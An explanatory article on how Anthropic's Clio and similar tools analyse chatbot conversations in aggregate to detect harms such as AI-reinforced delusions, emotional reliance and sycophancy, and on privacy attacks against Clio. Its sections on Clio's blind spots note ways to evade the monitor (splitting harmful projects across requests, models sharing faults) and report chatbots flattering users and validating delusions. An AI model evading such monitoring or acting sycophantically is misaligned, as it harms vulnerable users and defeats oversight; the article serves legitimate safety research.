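# Privacy-preserving analysis of AI conversations as an early warning of harm

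## What it means to watch for harm across millions of conversations

Aggregate analysis of AI conversations studies many conversations at once and reports only totals and descriptions of groups, never a single conversation. Companies that run chatbots use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, rather than staff to read the conversations. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published its system in December 2024 under the name Clio and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used automated measurement in October 2025 to estimate how many of its users show signs of a mental health emergency or of an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. Companies use much of this work to learn what people use their products for. It may also serve as an early warning, if it lets a company notice that its product is harming people in time to act.

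### The harms that made it urgent

Watching for harm across conversations had been a research interest, but in 2025 two kinds of harm made it urgent. In one, a chatbot reinforces a user's delusions. The psychologist Genevieve Bartuski explains in TechRadar's *Do you have ‘AI psychosis’?* that a delusion is a belief a person keeps despite evidence to the contrary. Delusions are a core feature of psychosis, a loss of contact with shared reality. People had delusions about radios and televisions long before chatbots existed, but chatbots answer the user and can validate unreasonable thoughts, as an expert interviewed by the Harvard Gazette (2026) points out. The expert adds that the publicly reported cases often involve conversations of thousands of messages.

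The press called this "AI psychosis", which is not a formal diagnosis. ScienceAlert's *Cases of 'AI Psychosis' Are Being Reported. How Dangerous Is It?* found no evidence that AI causes psychosis outright, though some clinicians suspect that it can trigger or prolong an episode in people already at risk. Better data came in October 2026 from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where clinicians had seen a rise in patients with AI-related delusions and searched the records of 215,712 people in mental health care. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), they found that the condition was rare overall and most common among people in a first episode of psychosis. An early-warning system for this harm therefore has to detect rare events.

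The other harm is emotional reliance, an attachment to a chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT that they like talking to it more than to real people. There is little evidence of how often such attachment does damage. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* describes an American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 US psychologists, in which 35% said they had patients who used AI as an auxiliary therapist and most worried about possible harms, including dependence. The survey did not measure how often those harms occur. Still, ChatGPT has so many users that even a tiny rate means many people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania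 (a state of abnormally high energy and mood), which Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculates to be about 560,000 people.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests, may contribute to both harms. For example, a chatbot might assure someone that a plainly failing business plan is brilliant. Platformer also reports an experiment in which Stanford researchers had more than 1,000 volunteers discuss real and hypothetical situations with chatbots. Volunteers who received sycophantic answers felt more justified in what they had done and were less willing to make up after an argument. They also rated those answers more highly and trusted the chatbots more. Users may therefore be slow to complain about sycophancy, which is one reason for companies to look for it in the conversations themselves.

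### What a log holds, and why staff do not simply read it

A conversation log is the stored record of what a user and a chatbot wrote to each other. WildChat is a public dataset of logs from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access to a chatbot. According to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), it includes the full text of both sides, the model, the time, the number of turns, the language, the results of automatic moderation, the user's country and state, and a hashed (scrambled) version of the user's IP address. Account exports contain less information. Those that 36 US undergraduates donated for *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) held a little more than a year of messages and replies, with timestamps and automatically generated titles. The exports carried no direct identifiers, but the researchers still removed identifying details from the text because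 what students type can be revealing in itself.

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). If each user held one conversation a week and each conversation took a minute to read, reading them all would require 500,000 people working full time. A sample of a few thousand conversations gives a fair picture of common uses, but sampling works badly for rare harms. If a sign of harm appears in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 would contain about one example, which is too few to show a trend.

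Scale is not the only difficulty. In *Clio*, the paper that introduced Anthropic's system, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) add that reviewing conversations is repetitive and can expose reviewers to distressing material, and that users share sensitive personal and business information with chatbots. Even a summary can do harm if it is too specific. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives examples of what a leak might reveal, such as a named person's discussion of their bankruptcy with Claude or sensitive information about the members of one recognisable local congregation.

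Companies use software to read the conversations and limit what the analysis can reveal. One limit is an aggregation threshold, the minimum number of users and conversations a group must have before anyone may see it. Another is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes what a company publishes. Companies achieve this by adding carefully measured random noise to the statistics. OpenAI (2026) applies both limits to Signals, its public statistics on ChatGPT use.

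A model can misread a conversation, or a badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that the privacy protections make such errors hard to catch, because no one can read the underlying conversations.

### The parts of a sensor

To turn totals and summaries into a warning, aggregate analysis needs an input, a measure, a baseline, an alarm level and someone who acts.

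Suppose a company wants to know whether users are growing dependent on its chatbot. Its input might be a random sample of 100,000 conversations a week. From each sample it computes a measure, such as the share of conversations in which a user calls the chatbot their only confidant. The baseline is the measure's usual value and normal variation, perhaps 30 conversations in 10,000, give or take 2. The company also sets an alarm level in advance, perhaps 36 in 10,000, at which somebody must investigate. That person needs the authority to change the model, restrict an account or warn the public.

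Analysts can identify some harms without a baseline. In September 2024 Anthropic found a network of automated accounts that used similarly built prompts to produce spam for search engines. According to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), no individual conversation broke the company's rules, but the pattern across accounts did, and the company removed the network. Anthropic forbids such activity at any level, so it could act without knowing how common the activity usually was. Mental distress does require a baseline because, as OpenAI observes, it exists in every human society, so some will appear in the logs of even a harmless chatbot. Only a rise above the usual level, or a difference between models, could suggest that the product contributes to it. OpenAI also cautions that its future figures may not be directly comparable with past ones because its measuring tools keep changing. When they aren't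 comparable, the company has to establish a new baseline before it can tell whether distress is rising or falling.

This monitoring is meant to shorten the detection lag, the time between the start of a harm and its recognition by someone able to act. The delusion cases give a rough idea of how long that lag can be. In April 2025, according to Platformer, ChatGPT became sycophantic enough to push users into harmful spirals of delusion. In August, Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association said in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the field still lacked empirical evidence and had mostly anecdotes. OpenAI published its estimates at the end of October, and the Vanderbilt study followed almost a year later. People inside OpenAI may have understood parts of the problem much sooner than these publication dates suggest, but outsiders waited about six months for a first estimate,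 which came from the only organisation that held the logs.

### Grouping and counting

A company can search its logs in two ways, and they are good at different things.

Open-ended grouping starts without a list of harms. For every conversation, a model answers a question, called a facet, such as what the user is trying to do or what mood they seem to be in. Software then clusters conversations whose answers are similar in meaning, and a model writes a title and short description for each cluster. Clio handles open questions this way. An analyst browsing the titles may find something nobody had thought to ask about.

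Staff first write down what counts as, for example, a sign of mania. A classifier, a model that sorts messages or conversations into set categories, then applies that definition to each one. The results are used to estimate prevalence, which is the share of users, conversations or messages that show the sign in a given period. These shares can differ because one troubled user may write hundreds of messages.

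Classification misses whatever its designers did not foresee. Anthropic's existing safety classifiers sometimes missed forbidden content when a user asked Claude to translate it, and Anthropic reports that Clio caught those conversations. OpenAI did not add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models until October 2025, when public reports of such cases were already common.

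Grouping conversations is a poor way to count them. Anthropic warns that two runs of its tool on the same data will produce different clusters, and that the tool may split one topic across several of them. A cluster may therefore look a fifth larger than last month only because the tool split the conversations differently. The company recommends using classifiers to measure how common a category is and clusters to understand what it contains.

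Researchers can use classifiers and topic sorting together. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, ran every conversation through four classifiers and also sorted each country's conversations into between 36 and 53 topics. Because people had donated their chats, the researchers could check the classifiers against human labels. A company that has promised not to read its users' chats cannot do this as freely.

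### How a classifier goes wrong

A classifier makes two kinds of mistakes, and when a harm is rare, the less obvious kind distorts the count more. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations, 20 contain a sign of emotional reliance.

| | Sign present | Sign absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Prevalence here is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of cases with the sign that the classifier flags: 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of cases without the sign that it correctly leaves alone: 931 of 980, or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really have the sign, and it is only 16 of 65, about 25%. The classifier looks respectable by its recall and specificity, yet three of its four alarms are false, simply because there are so many more ordinary conversations in which to make a mistake.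 In general:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ [recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Precision falls as the sign gets rarer. If it appears in one conversation in 10,000, then even with specificity raised to 99.9%, the classifier would find 80 of the 100 real cases in a million conversations and raise about 1,000 false alarms, a precision of roughly 7%. OpenAI makes the same comparison with medical tests for rare diseases, and says it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall.

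False alarms are less of a problem when only the total matters, provided their rate is known. The classifier in the table flags 6.5% of conversations, more than three times the true share. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate and dividing by 0.75 (recall plus specificity minus one) gives the true share of 2%. But to measure recall and specificity, someone has to compare the classifier's results with conversations whose true category is known, and privacy rules make it hard to use real conversations for that.

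The false positive rate also has to stay constant. If specificity fell from 95% to 94%, perhaps because users had adopted new slang, the classifier would flag about 10 more conversations in every 1,000. If the true number of cases doubled from 20 to 40, it would flag 15 more. An analyst who saw only the total would struggle to tell whether harm had doubled or the classifier had become slightly less accurate.

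### Two open questions

All of this assumes that a harmful conversation contains a visible sign. Diffuse influence is a small shift in many people's beliefs or choices that no single conversation reveals. A chatbot would have this kind of influence if it described one election candidate slightly more warmly than another, in answers that each passed as fair. Each conversation would be in the "sign absent" column. Risks such as self-harm do leave signs, but OpenAI concedes that these signs can be subtle, spread across messages, or hidden in otherwise ordinary conversations.

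In Clio, the model that talks to users (the monitored model) and the model that reads and judges those conversations (the monitor model) are both versions of Claude. If training has taught the monitored model to write flattering answers as though they were helpful, a closely related monitor model may also grade them as helpful, and the count of sycophantic answers would stay low however many there were.

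We need to find out whether this kind of sensor can detect diffuse influence, and whether it fails when the monitor model shares the faults of the model it monitors.

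## How Clio groups conversations into readable patterns

Clio turns a large sample of conversations into a map of named groups, and most analysts who use it see only the map. An invented conversation can illustrate the steps in between. Ruth, a nurse in a small town in Ohio, asks Claude to help her write a text message telling her sister Dana that she can't come to dinner on Sunday. Claude drafts one, Ruth asks for something warmer, and Claude tries again. While thanking Claude, Ruth adds that she would rather spend the evening talking to it anyway.

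A company worried about emotional reliance would want to notice that last remark. Whether Clio detects it depends mostly on what the analyst asks.

### Reading the conversation

A run starts with a sample of conversations, which Tamkin and colleagues drew in two ways. For some analyses they picked conversations at random, so Ruth's short exchange was as likely to be picked as a conversation with a thousand messages. For others they picked Claude's replies at random and kept the conversations containing them, which gives long conversations more weight. The choice matters for studying delusions because a sample of replies would contain more of the very long conversations typical of the reported cases. An analyst can also narrow the sample with a screener, a yes-or-no question that a model answers about each conversation. Before the 2024 US election, for example, the team screened for conversations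 even loosely related to US politics or voting.

Clio then determines the facets of each conversation. An ordinary program can compute a few of them, such as the number of turns. For the rest, the 2024 version of Clio used Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model. One of the main facets is the user's overall request, which the model has to describe in at most two sentences. For Ruth, it might write that the user wanted help with a message declining a family dinner. Other facets are categories or numbers, such as the conversation's language or a rating from 1 to 5, and Clio tallies those.

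The first of Clio's four privacy layers acts at this step. Anthropic instructs the model to leave out names, locations and all other proper nouns, so the summary omits Ruth, Dana and Ohio. It probably also omits Ruth's remark about spending the evening with Claude, because that was not part of her request. An analyst would need another facet to find the remark, perhaps "How does the user describe their relationship with the assistant?" The grouping that follows uses only the summaries, so it cannot recover anything they omit.

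### From summaries to clusters

To group summaries by meaning, Clio needs to measure how similar they are. It uses a public embedding model to turn each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. These numbers work like the coordinates of a point in 768-dimensional space, and the model is trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. "Decline a family dinner by text" should land near "write a polite note turning down a wedding invitation", even though the two share almost no words, and far from "fix a memory error in a Python script".

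A method called k-means then divides the points into k clusters, where the analyst chooses the number k. It begins with k centres, often placed at random, and repeats two steps. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average position of the points assigned to it. It stops when no point changes cluster. Along the way it reduces the total squared distance between the points and their centres:

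total = Σ ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the position of summary i and cᵢ is the centre of its cluster.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose six summaries sit at 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 on a line, k is 2, and the centres start at 2 and 3. In the first round, the summaries at 1 and 2 join the first centre and the other four join the second. The centres then move to the averages of their groups, 1.5 and 9. The summary at 3 is now closer to 1.5 than to 9, so it switches groups. The centres move to 2 and 11, and no more summaries switch, which leaves the two obvious groups of 1, 2, 3 and 10, 11, 12.

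Tamkin and colleagues describe real conversations as a continuum of types without clear gaps, but k-means still divides them into k clusters. Ruth's conversation might join a cluster about declining invitations or one about family tensions, depending on where the boundaries fall. For large datasets, k can run into the thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because someone could use them to work out how much coordinated activity they could carry out before it formed its own cluster.

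The aggregation thresholds, Clio's second privacy layer, apply once the clusters exist, and Clio discards Ruth's cluster if it falls below them.

In *CALLIOPE*, Google researchers Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) call this part of the design convoluted and lossy because one model writes a rich summary, the embedding reduces it to a fixed-length list of numbers, and another model then has to reconstruct what the members of a cluster have in common. They also argue that fixed embeddings are weak at discovering topics that emerged after the embedding model was trained. If they are right, this is a serious weakness in an early-warning system, since conversations that use a new drug's street name might be grouped with unrelated subjects. Their own system, Calliope, uses no embeddings. It counts keywords across all the documents, and a model then proposes topics from the most common keywords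 and assigns each document to a topic. But they tested it on fixed collections such as banking queries and film reviews, so their results do not show whether it would detect a new topic sooner than Clio. Calliope also works on one batch of data at a time, and they list handling a continuous stream of new conversations as an unsolved problem.

### Names, a hierarchy and a map

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the 2024 version, gives each cluster a name and a description. It reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries outside the cluster closest to its centre, so it can describe what sets the cluster apart. Ruth's cluster might be named "Write polite messages declining social invitations".

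Two more privacy layers apply to this text. Anthropic instructs the model that writes it to exclude private information. A model then rates each finished name and description from 1 (it could identify a person) to 5 (it could identify nobody), and Clio removes clusters that score too low. None of the four layers mathematically guarantees privacy, and outside researchers have since tried to break them.

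Thousands of clusters are still too many to read through, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the cluster names and descriptions, then uses k-means again to group them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters, because the full list may be too long for Claude to read at once. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicate categories, assigns every cluster to the category that fits best and renames each category to fit its contents. Clio repeats this until the top level is short enough to read. The number of clusters shrinks by about the same factor at each level, so a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top has about 100 in the middle. Ruth's cluster might sit under "Draft personal messages to family and friends", which might itself sit under "Help with writing and communication".

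Finally, software reduces the 768 dimensions to two and shows the analyst a map of the clusters, with similar ones near each other. The analyst can zoom in, browse the hierarchy as a tree, or see how the make-up of a cluster has changed over time. They can also colour the map by a second facet, which may be the best chance of noticing users like Ruth. If that facet is whether users say they prefer Claude's company to other people's, a cluster about declining invitations might stand out in colour even though nothing in its title suggests a problem.

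Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. Reading and summarising the conversations costs $45.00, naming the clusters $3.75 and building the hierarchy $0.06. The estimate uses 2024 prices and assumes one summary per conversation and an average length of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Extra facets would add to the cost, and a conversation of several thousand messages would cost far more to read than Ruth's. At the estimated rate, though, a company could process a billion ordinary conversations for about $490,000, so cost is unlikely to stop a large AI company from looking.

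### How well it recovers topics

Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole pipeline on conversations that Claude had written about known topics. They chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning and investment. Claude invented narrower topics within each category, wrote users' messages in 15 languages and replied to them, which produced 19,476 transcripts. Clio summarised and clustered these without help. The researchers then gave it the 20 categories and had it assign each cluster to the best match. It recovered the right category with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy was above 92% in every language.

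This test was easier than real use because Claude had written each transcript around a single topic, whereas real users change the subject, and because Clio received the list of correct categories before the last step. When Clio generated its own categories, most were sensible, but it put a good share of the conversations about geopolitics into a group titled "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Accuracy also fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 transcripts about harmful or unethical subjects, the kind of material that matters most for detecting harm. The researchers think that Claude's evasiveness about such material made both the transcripts and the sorting worse, and that some of the categories overlapped.

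Staff also checked results from real conversations by hand and judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The main failure was that summaries of long conversations about several things left out some of the user's requests, though they usually kept the more harmful ones. In a separate check of 5,904 cluster assignments, an average of 3% of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of these errors were subtle, such as a question about a stock that ended up among business case studies.

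These accuracy figures are little evidence of how well Clio detects emotional reliance or sycophancy. According to guidance Anthropic published in August 2026, they come from facets about a conversation's topic. The original paper did not validate facets that judge the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, and Anthropic warns against citing the paper's accuracy figures in support of them. The test therefore gives some reason to trust Clio's report that Ruth wanted to decline an invitation, but there would be almost no reason to trust a report that she is becoming attached to Claude.

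Later work shows that such judgements need care. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used Clio to study about 250,000 Claude conversations, with facets such as how much control the user kept and how much was at stake in the task. For each facet, they first labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with a model's. The labels agreed only 56% of the time, so the team reworded the questions until the model matched them on all ten.

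The rewording surely helped, but ten conversations are very few. A facet that gives the right answer three times in four would get ten out of ten about 6% of the time by luck, and the team had adjusted its questions to fit those same ten. The team also ran a trial on 10,000 WildChat conversations to test whether the answers varied enough to be informative. As a result, it extended three scales from five points to six to discourage the model from defaulting to the middle value of 3. Shao and colleagues could not check any labels against the Claude conversations themselves and expect some to be wrong.

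### Safety mode

The version of Clio described so far hides the people behind the clusters. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that its safety staff use a different version. This version drops the aggregation thresholds and the cluster audit, and staff can link its results back to individual accounts. Only a few authorised people may see those results. When a cluster looks suspicious, designated reviewers can read flagged conversations and decide what to do. Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on a cluster alone.

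Tamkin and colleagues report three kinds of abuse that this version caught. The first was the spam network of September 2024, which appeared as a large cluster of requests for search keywords on the same topic. The second was a set of accounts that all used the same complicated prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic forbids such content but does not generally remove an account for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated. The third was the unauthorized resale of access to Claude, which staff found through heavy traffic from several accounts.

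Grouping by meaning was important here because several of these operations used formats that a simple search for matching text would have missed. The operations also suited Clio unusually well, because the spam and role-play accounts produced many similar conversations, whose summaries form a tight cluster. People who are losing touch with reality, by contrast, do not coordinate. One may want help with a theory of physics and another with a complaint about a neighbour, so a facet about the user's request would put their conversations in different clusters.

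Anthropic has also used Clio to look for problems it had not foreseen. When Claude became able to operate a computer in October 2024, staff ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which it did so, then used the results to refine their safety measures and act against accounts that broke the rules. In the months before the US election, they clustered the conversations that the politics screener had selected. Many clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Others led staff to run Clio again, do a limited amount of manual reading and remove some accounts, mostly for producing campaign material, which Anthropic prohibits. These cases show that Clio can find abuse nobody had specifically searched for, but not what share of such abuse it finds.

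### Checking the safety classifiers

Anthropic also runs classifiers that flag harmful conversations, and Clio provides a separate check on them. Tamkin and colleagues took 500,000 conversations from two weeks in the autumn of 2024 and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each one a "concern score" from 1 (such as a friendly chat about favourite books) to 5 (such as an explicit threat of violence). For each cluster, they compared the average concern score with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged.

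The correlation between the two measures was 0.71, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive linear one. Across clusters, each measure therefore accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.71 squared is about 0.5). The measures broadly agree, but averages over many conversations usually agree better than judgements of single conversations.

The disagreements were more useful. In some clusters, the classifiers flagged many conversations that the concern score rated as harmless. They flagged job seekers' requests for advice on their own résumés, probably because a résumé is full of personal information. They also flagged programming questions related to security, requests for help choosing a profile picture, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

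In other clusters, the concern score was high but the classifiers flagged too few conversations. They often missed translated material, and they flagged only 60% of a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content and 31% of one about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. Users whose requests were missed did not necessarily get what they wanted, since Claude may have refused.

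For this comparison, the researchers treated the concern score as correct. They had some evidence for this, because staff had rated the same 200 conversations whose summaries they checked, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the model's. But the safety tools had already flagged half of those conversations, so the set probably contained more clear-cut cases than ordinary traffic does. The concern score and the classifiers may also measure different things. For example, the scale lists potential self-harm as an example of a 4, but a user in distress may not be breaking any rule. A bigger limitation is that the method finds errors only where the two measures disagree, so it misses any harm that both overlook.

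### What Clio can miss

Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding rare behaviour, however serious. If a sign of mania appears in one conversation in 10,000, a run on 100,000 conversations will contain about ten examples, far fewer than the 100 conversations per cluster assumed in their cost estimate. Even if all ten had nearly identical summaries, k-means would probably put them in a larger cluster nearby. If they did form their own cluster, the aggregation thresholds might remove it. An analyst can get around this by screening a much larger sample for signs of mania and clustering only the matches. But then the analyst has to know what to look for, which gives up much of the advantage of open-ended grouping.

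Clio also cannot prove that a harm is absent. If no cluster about mania appears, the sample may contain no manic users. It may also contain too few to form a cluster, their summaries may have left out the signs, or a vague title may cover them. Someone who wants to avoid detection can spread a harmful project over several requests, or over several companies' models, so that no part of it looks suspicious. The lack of a cluster is therefore weak evidence that all is well, though finding one can be a good reason to investigate.

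Some of Clio's limits come from the model that reads the conversations. It may misinterpret slang or sarcasm, miss the significance of recent news, or invent a detail. Better models should reduce those errors, but Clio will still cover only people's conversations with Claude. If a user stops visiting her sister, for example, the logs may not show it.

### How the results can mislead

By August 2026, Anthropic had seen clusters misread often enough that it published guidance on interpreting them, written for outside researchers using the tool. The guidance advises reading cluster names and descriptions as Claude's interpretations rather than as measurements.

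One common mistake is to ask a question about every conversation without letting Claude answer that it doesn't apply. Anthropic gives the example of a facet about the user's attitude to running. Claude will supply an attitude even for someone who asked only for book recommendations, perhaps reasoning that a person who likes reading prefers to sit still. The effect is worse with questions about harm. If an analyst asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault in all of them, however trivial, and ordinary conversations will end up in clusters that describe problems. For Ruth's conversation, it might answer that Claude wrongly helped her avoid her family. Anthropic recommends offering an explicit "nothing notable" answer, or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations before clustering them.

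The descriptions also tend towards the most harmful interpretation. This is partly deliberate, since Clio's prompts make names that clearly describe harmful behaviour "slightly preferred" because a safety team would rather look into a false alarm than miss a real problem. Claude also tends to name an issue when asked about harm, so it can describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". A cluster's name tends to emphasise its most worrying members, so it can sound more serious than a typical conversation in the cluster. For example, a cluster called "Encourage users to withdraw from family" might consist mainly of conversations with people who were too busy to see their family one Sunday.

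Careful wording of the questions helps, but it is hard to know when the wording is good enough. Anthropic (2026) found that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations, probably because WildChat users lean towards casual and creative requests. In one case, Anthropic withheld an entire facet from an outside team's results because it strongly suspected a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions.

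Clusters are least reliable for counting. Runs on the same data differ partly because Claude describes the same behaviour in different words each time, and the wording determines which cluster a summary joins. Claude might summarise Ruth's request as declining an invitation in one run and as managing a family relationship in the next, which could put the same conversation in a different cluster. The current version of Clio also merges clusters that are too small to pass the aggregation thresholds, so one cluster may combine unrelated activities.

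Another problem is that Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics, and all but one of those topics go uncounted. Harms mentioned only in passing are the most likely to be missed. Suppose that in 100,000 conversations, 2,000 users say they prefer Claude to other people, but 1,500 of them, like Ruth, say it while asking for something else. Clustering by request would put those 1,500 under messages, recipes and homework, leaving at most 500 in a cluster about attachment. A forced question would cause the opposite error, by adding people who had shown no signs of attachment to the count. The number of people affected could therefore be higher or lower than the size of the cluster.

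Because of these problems, Anthropic advises measuring prevalence with classifiers instead. A classifier can check every conversation for the same thing, such as whether the user says they prefer Claude's company to other people's, so it can count Ruth whatever else she was asking for. The categories also stay the same from month to month. But judging attachment involves a kind of judgement about emotion that Clio's original tests didn't cover, so a classifier for attachment needs its own test before anyone relies on the count.

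## Whether the privacy protections hold, and what they hide

A company that monitors conversations for harm wants its analysts to be able to learn that thousands of people talk to Claude about their families, without a stranger being able to learn that Ruth, a nurse from Ohio, is one of them. Anthropic built Clio with layers of filters that usually remove private details. Differential privacy instead puts a provable limit on what the results can reveal about any one person, but makes them somewhat less detailed.

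### Filters and proofs

In Clio, a model leaves names out of its summaries, software drops small clusters, and another model checks the finished descriptions. Any of these filters can fail, and the design relies on them not all missing the same detail. Anthropic tells users that it has validated through extensive testing that Clio's outputs contain no identifiable private information, but tests cover only the attacks that someone thought to try. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) add in *URANIA* that the protection depends on how well a particular language model follows its instructions, so it may not carry over to the next model.

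Differential privacy is a promise about the whole process, whatever the attack. Suppose that x is a set of conversations that includes Ruth's, and x′ is the same set without it. M is the process that turns conversations into a published report, including some deliberate randomness. The process satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every set E of possible reports,

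Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E]

Pr means probability, e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number the company chooses. E could be all the reports that mention declined invitations. The inequality limits how much more likely such a report becomes when Ruth's conversation is in the data. It must also hold with x and x′ swapped, which limits how much more likely the report becomes when her conversation is left out.

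A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 22,000 when ε is 10. Suppose someone puts the odds that Ruth's conversation was in the data at 1 to 100. At ε = 1, reading the report could raise those odds to at most 2.7 to 100. Many systems use a looser version that adds a tiny number δ (delta) to the right-hand side, so very unlikely outcomes can exceed the limit.

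Companies usually meet the definition by adding random noise to counts. In an example from Anthropic, Clio reports a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium, and suppresses the "high" category because it is too small. A reader can work out that one conversation was left over. Anthropic does not treat this as a harm in itself, since nobody can tell whose conversation it was. With noise, the report might give 71% and 27%, and a reader could not tell whether the remainder was one person, several or nobody.

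### What gets through the filters

Cluster descriptions that quote users are the easiest to exploit. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations, at a rate of 60%, then clustered the conversations. When the cluster descriptions quoted example conversations, planted strings leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Mehta then withheld clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and ran a program that deletes text shaped like an email address or phone number. Together these measures stopped the leaks, but they reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32.

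These results are weak evidence about whether Clio leaks, because Clio describes clusters in new words, as Mehta recommends, instead of quoting users. The defences' perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because Mehta's deletion rules included patterns that matched the planted strings. The loss of clusters is more informative, since even a modest minimum hid two in every five clusters in a small dataset.

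*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports a much harder test of Clio's privacy protections. The attacker is an outsider who wants to find out which disease a particular person discussed with Claude. The attacker already knows the person's age, gender and at least one symptom, perhaps from a friend, and has a list of diseases the person might have. The attacker also knows which models Clio uses and the minimum cluster size. They cannot see any logs, but they can open accounts, hold conversations that end up in Clio's sample, and read the published cluster descriptions.

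The researchers did not attack the real Clio. They ran their own copy on 1,000 WildChat conversations and added invented medical conversations for 100 imaginary patients, one patient at a time. The attacker's planted conversations were meant to join the patient's cluster and cause its description to reveal the disease. In the most careful version of the attack, the attacker named a disease only when a description seemed to give it away. The results depended heavily on which company's models ran the copy:

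| Models running the copy of Clio | Patients for whom the attacker named a disease | Share of those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The 65% figure in the paper's abstract therefore comes from a version of Clio that Anthropic does not run. Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude, and with Claude models the attack worked on about one patient in six, which is still a serious failure. An attacker who guessed from the known facts alone, without reading any clusters, was right only 22% of the time and could not tell which guesses were right.

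The attack also got weaker as the dataset grew, because the planted conversations were less likely to join the right cluster. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it succeeded for 26% of patients in a dataset of 1,000 conversations, 8% in one of 10,000 and 2%, or two imaginary patients, in one of 100,000. Annamalai and colleagues reply that privacy has to hold for everyone, and that the attack's answers for those two patients were correct.

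Clio's last filter, an auditing model, flagged none of the 163 clusters from which the attacker extracted the disease across the four model families. It gave more than half of them its top privacy score. The stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender are common information. Using a stronger model as the auditor did not help.

Part of the problem arises before any attack, because Claude 3 Haiku, which writes the summaries in the 2024 version of Clio, left the disease in 49% of them. Its instructions are to remove names and other identifying details, which don't obviously include a disease. Analysts of health conversations also need to know the disease. If a filter removed every mention of one, they couldn't use Clio to notice that people with a certain illness were getting bad advice.

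### Anthropic's reply and the audit

The researchers told Anthropic about the weakness before publishing. Anthropic questioned how feasible the scenario was but acknowledged the risk from this class of attack. It said it was exploring better filtering of sensitive details in both the summaries and the cluster descriptions, and tighter limits on who could use Clio.

Anthropic also widened access in 2026, running studies for outside research groups in the spring and publishing the resulting clusters in August. With the clusters it published a threat model, a statement of which attacks the system should withstand. Anthropic counts it as a harm if someone can link a named person, a small group or an organisation to their use of Claude, or learn a sensitive fact about them. One of its examples is inferring that a particular person has a serious medical condition, so the leaks in the experiment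 would count as failures by Anthropic's own definition. Anthropic assumes the attacker is competent and motivated, knows how Clio works, and has access to the best AI models and all public information.

Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to act as that attacker. They had two weeks, the threat model, the clusters and $1,000 of Claude credits, with an offer of more. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic did not consider this a violation, since the project has many unrelated users, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

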